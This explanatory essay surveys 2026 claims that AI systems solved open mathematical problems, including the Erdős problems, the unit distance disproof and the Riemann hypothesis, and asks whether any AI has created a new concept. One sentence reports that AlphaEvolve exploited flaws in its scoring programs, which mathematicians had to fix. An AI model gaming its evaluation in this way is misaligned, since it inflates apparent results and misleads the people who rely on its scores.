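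In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model wrote millions of short programs and software kept the best ones. The system found a larger solution than any previously known to a puzzle about sets of points with no three in a line. Google's "co-scientist" proposed five explanations for a biological finding, including one that researchers had confirmed but not yet published. A sceptic later found that the researchers had apparently published a related result and given it to the system.

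When someone asked what would count, Wyeth said that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production", but that proving any open conjecture would also count, as long as nobody had made it up for the purpose. AI systems have since settled many open conjectures, so his claim is out of date by the second standard. But the results of 2026 are much better evidence that AI systems can solve problems than that they can produce concepts.

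### Chess ideas that grandmasters didn't have

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, so it had no human games to copy. In 2023 Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked inside its network for ideas that people lacked. They took positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the preferred line. Each candidate concept was a list of numbers, v₁, v₂ and so on, such that

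v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … is higher for the preferred line

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activity of the network's units. The researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried some new puzzles. All four did better the second time. The sample is tiny, and the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect AlphaZero's odd style of move. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a trained network can form abstractions that are new to people and that people can learn. The main weakness is that nobody could define the concepts, which the players had only as examples and the researchers only as lists of numbers.

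Mathematicians have also used language models to search for better constructions. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner reported on 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. It matched the best known answer to most of them, improved on several, and sometimes turned answers for particular sizes into a formula for every size. It also exploited flaws in the scoring programs, which the mathematicians then had to fix. People decided what counted as a better answer, and the results were mostly specific constructions rather than new theory.

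### Two problems from Paul Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and AI systems had solved several by spring 2026, mostly with standard techniques. One exception was Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as the primes. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Liam Price, who has no formal mathematical training, got ChatGPT to solve it in April 2026.

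Earlier attempts first translated the problem into probability theory. ChatGPT left it in its original form, but Tao said its solution still implicitly connected whole numbers with probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto used software to verify the proof in Lean. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

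A month later, an internal OpenAI model settled the much more famous problem of how many pairs among n dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart.

A square grid with one-centimetre spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each dot has four neighbours and each pair involves two dots. Erdős found in 1946 that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is a fifth of a centimetre, then dots five steps apart along a row are one centimetre apart. So are dots separated by three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each dot away from the edge now has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Even finer grids give more partners, but the number rises very slowly as the grid grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he thought that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would eventually stay below

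n^(1 + ε)

OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε, however large n gets. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, including Litt and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, checked and simplified the proof and commented on what it meant in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

To see how it works, call the dot a steps across and b steps up a + bi, where i² = −1. The step (3 + 4i) ÷ 5 then has length 1. It comes from the fact that 5 is no longer prime in this number system:

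5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

(2 + i) ÷ (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) ÷ 5

Putting the other factor on top gives a different step of length 1, (3 − 4i) ÷ 5. A second prime that splits in this way, such as 13, doubles the number of choices. But the steps then require dividing by 65 instead of 5, so the grid has to be 13 times finer, with 169 times as many dots in the same area.

OpenAI's model avoided this drawback by using number systems with more and more dimensions. In a suitable system of f dimensions, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a choice, so every added dimension multiplies the number of unit steps, although 101 is still the only prime the steps divide by. Each point of this larger grid corresponds to a list of f positions on a page, and keeping only the first position puts the whole grid on one page without merging any points. In these number systems, a step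 with length 1 in the first position also has length 1 in all the others.

More dimensions bring costs too, because the grid gets sparser and some combinations of factors don't correspond to a number in the system. In certain families of number systems, though, each dimension adds only a limited cost, and enough choices can outweigh it. Suppose each extra dimension multiplies the number of dots by 1,000 and the number of pairs by 2,000. Then

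n = 1,000^f

pairs = 2,000^f ≈ n^1.10

The extra 0.10 in the exponent is the same for every f, which Erdős thought was impossible. In Alon and colleagues' version, the true figure is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This improvement is too small to see in a drawing, but it refutes the conjecture. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) examined its size within the same month.

### What was new about the disproof

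Most parts of the construction already existed. Erdős's grid is its simplest case. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had built the families of number systems in 1964, and mathematicians had since used them to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. A paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh contained a similar method for getting useful numbers from primes that split.

The new part was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit while counting steps of length 1, and then to flatten the result into an answer about dots on a page. Alon and colleagues call the growing dimensions a "novel ingredient". The model's written reasoning shows roughly how the idea came up. It considered that the best arrangements might come from extremely complicated equations, wondered whether this complexity could be a source of counterexamples, and concluded that "Number fields deserve a closer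 look." (Number fields are the number systems in question.)

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains that people had missed this because few were likely to meet all four conditions for finding it. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed, persist with generalising the old grid, and know enough about these families of number systems to see that existing theory would complete the argument. The model had the knowledge and could spend time on an approach that looked unpromising.

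Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn the next day that it was a disproof, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He and his colleagues have been working on a way to measure this sort of difficulty. Imagine giving an expert hints in the form of yes-or-no answers. The difficulty of a proof is then roughly

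2^k + t

where k is the number of such answers the expert needs and t is the time it takes to finish the proof with their help. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of them. With 10 answers there are 1,024 sequences to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

Gowers guessed that finding the unit distance disproof would take few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a closely related Erdős problem would take many more. He admitted that this was wild speculation, but counting hints is a more useful way to judge novelty than asking whether a proof contains anything new, because almost every proof does, and most also contain a lot that's old. He also said that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", and he expected more AI solutions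 that would be harder to explain away.

### From one problem to hundreds

This table shows the main mathematical claims of 2026, with their latest known status in early December.

| Claim | Date | Who has checked it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | April | Specialists; Lean | Solved |
| Unit distance disproof | May | Nine mathematicians | Correct, since simplified |
| Two-thirds of zeta zeros | August | Anthropic staff; Lean | Others have re-proved and improved it |
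| Navier–Stokes, a version with an outside force | 8 September | Lean; a Cambridge-led team | Code and paper don't match; credit in dispute |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | 6 October | Lean for about 42% of main results; specialists for some | Three withdrawn, at least 14 repaired |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October | Experts have the model's output | No verdict yet |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Independent review in preparation | No verdict yet |
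| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five physicists, in private | Proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities; others | Certified, but nobody fully understands it |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted papers on related equations the same day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, some of the key ideas came from people, and the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can come up with.

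Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the proof in OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but anyone who studies the paper to learn the idea may be studying an argument that the code doesn't verify.

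In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say they came from giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The company claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems the manuscripts covered and special cases of another 27 per cent. Even if every claim holds up, the model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems it was given. The number of successes is still extraordinary, and it partly answers Ruthenis's complaint that people pick problems they already know are ready to be solved. The answer would be stronger if OpenAI also published the failures, as the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked.

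Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals, all for errors. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other repairs, which they consider normal for work at this level. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about those without Lean proofs. The writing varies a lot. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of it AI garbage, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

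The three claims of 26 October are harder to assess. OpenAI says that its model proved the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about turning a needle around in as little space as possible, in every dimension. It published the model's output for this proof and for the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The company also says it has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that this proof is correct before releasing it. Until it is released, outsiders can't learn anything from it about how the model works.

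### Three results about the same function

The Riemann zeta function is zero at certain points, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The points that matter have a "real part" between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that it is always ½. AI systems produced three important results about this in four months.

In August Claude showed that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line and are "simple", meaning that no two coincide. The previous record was five-twelfths. Anthropic says the result came out of an attempt to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Before that, nobody had ruled out zeros from any strip of fixed width. The new bound limits the error in the best simple estimate of the number of primes up to 10⁸⁰ to roughly 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would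 limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that if a person had produced the October proof, "it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it doesn't show what the model normally achieves in about three hours.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s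 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication and a wait of at least two years before it considers an award.

Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof is most relevant to the upper limit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain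 had to be. He also says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The substitute is as good a candidate for a new concept as anything in this record. But Alpöge says that he supplied the general direction and that he doesn't yet understand all of Claude's part. In Gowers's terms, a very good expert gave the model some hints, and nobody knows how many bits of information those hints contained.

### An enzyme system with two sets of discoverers

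Discoveries in natural science are harder to credit to AI than mathematical proofs, because they can't be checked in Lean and people may have shared their unpublished work with the model. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

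If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude's discovery wasn't independent of theirs, though Claude could still have added something. Even if the group is wrong, the case is weak evidence about the upper limit. Finding a new enzyme system adds to what biologists know, but they already have the concept of an enzyme. A new way of classifying enzymes that explained things the old one couldn't would be better evidence.

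### Is it only recombination?

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written in August, sorts the AI results up to then into two kinds. Some were counterexamples, like one to the Jacobian conjecture, which was easy to check once the model had found it. The rest applied existing techniques that experts on the problem either didn't know or hadn't thought to use. The paper counts both kinds as creative, but says that none of the results required an extensive new theory.

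The point about counterexamples is now out of date. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 (21 per cent) of the 372 problems from October as solved by counterexample. Most of the others involve claims to have proved or disproved something in general.

The point about known techniques has held up better. In its October paper on the zeta function, OpenAI introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof in large part a "victory of human mathematics" because it relies on structures that people built.

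Other mathematicians don't count borrowing against the models. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to the October release, including one from Roman Sauer. His favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from the distant field of ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called both solutions "deeply creative". He also mentioned the common saying that mathematicians reuse the same few tricks.

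Sauer knew better than anyone where the trick came from, and he was still impressed. If using an old trick in a surprising place isn't creative, then most published mathematics isn't either. A reader had made a similar point to Wyeth in 2025, describing a process that looks a lot like a search through variations. A mathematician thinks of five ways to generalise something, finds that four are nonsense, and notices a useful trick while failing at the fifth.

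Most human mathematics recombines old ideas, but not all of it does so to the same extent. Around 1830 Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved by a formula. He looked at the ways of swapping an equation's solutions that preserve the relations between them, rather than manipulating the equation, and he studied the whole collection of swaps as an object in itself. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, and groups now help to describe crystals, subatomic particles and Rubik's cubes. Other people had studied swaps before Galois, so his work could be called recombination too, but he gave mathematicians something new to ask questions about, as Brahmagupta did when he gave rules for zero.

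Nothing in the record of 2026 is clearly a new concept introduced by an AI system. One reason could be that nobody asked for one. OpenAI gave its model problems to solve, and a proof solves a problem whether or not it contains a concept worth keeping. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed a few of the October problems itself, because those problems were oddly specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the suspicion is right, the model has also done some of the work of choosing conjectures, whereas the summer's research agents started from questions that people had chosen.

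Zahavy's argument that language models can't reach new physical assumptions isn't much affected either way, because he made an exception for mathematics.

### Has anyone adopted an idea from a model?

The closest an AI system has come so far to introducing a new concept is the unit distance construction. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week of the construction's publication, human researchers had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture. Being useful on other problems is much of what people expect from a new concept, although this technique is a way of building examples and not a new kind of object.

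Mathematicians have also built on other AI results. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of Claude's two-thirds result, which Lamzouri posted in September, and Knausgård's improvement to 67.35 per cent in October. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026) cites the generalised form of Alpöge's theorem, released only days earlier. *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (2026) comes with a Lean project that reuses 1,604 files from earlier work, some of them apparently OpenAI's, and adds 300 more. At several points, the paper's written argument follows the formal proof instead of a more usual method.

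In these cases people have reused a theorem, a proof or some code. Theorems can also lose their value quickly. Once the Riemann hypothesis was proved, OpenAI's October result about zeros above ⅞ became a special case of it. The two-thirds result became a consequence of it, because Hugh Montgomery had shown in the 1970s that it would follow from the hypothesis. If either proof matters in ten years, it will be because of its method.

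No definition devised by a model seems to have entered general use among mathematicians. One reason not to make too much of this is that the oldest result in the table is eight months old, while Galois's ideas took decades to be adopted. He died in 1832, his main work appeared in print only in 1846, and groups took decades more to become a standard subject.

Another difficulty is that hardly anyone can read the proofs. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed some technical complications from his own research, but he didn't know whether anybody understood it. The written version of the Riemann proof is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It could contain a useful new concept, but for now nobody would be able to use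 it.

Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that AI systems' proofs may be hard to follow partly because the systems fail to introduce definitions. A proof without definitions repeats the same reasoning wherever it is needed, much as the warehouse robot had to list four instructions before it had "take".

A team has reportedly compressed the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Landymore reports that Alpöge, who ran the project, has admitted to working loosely and expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. The extra length may therefore reflect how he ran the project, and it doesn't show that Claude is bad at choosing definitions. It would be more informative to know whether the short version depends on definitions that Claude introduced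 or on ones that the people compressing it had to add.

### A test for a new concept

To show that an AI system had created a concept, someone would need to identify a definition that wasn't in use before and show that other people or systems use it and that it makes further problems easier. Requiring use by others excludes private shorthand like the one GPT-6 Astra made up for each ARC-AGI-3 game, and requiring that it help with further problems excludes an abbreviation for a single proof.

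Mathematicians could take decades to adopt a definition, but researchers could test its usefulness in a few days. They could take a definition from a model's proof, choose 100 unsolved or unpublished problems in the same area, and have a different system attempt them with and without the definition. If it solved 30 with the definition and 18 without, that would be evidence that the definition helps. The system should also attempt the problems with an existing definition of similar length, in case any extra material helps. Specialists would have to confirm that the idea isn't already in the literature under another name. This is the hardest part, because a model trained on nearly all of the literature may have found the idea in a forgotten paper.

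Applying this test to the October results would require knowing where their definitions came from, but OpenAI released the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs.
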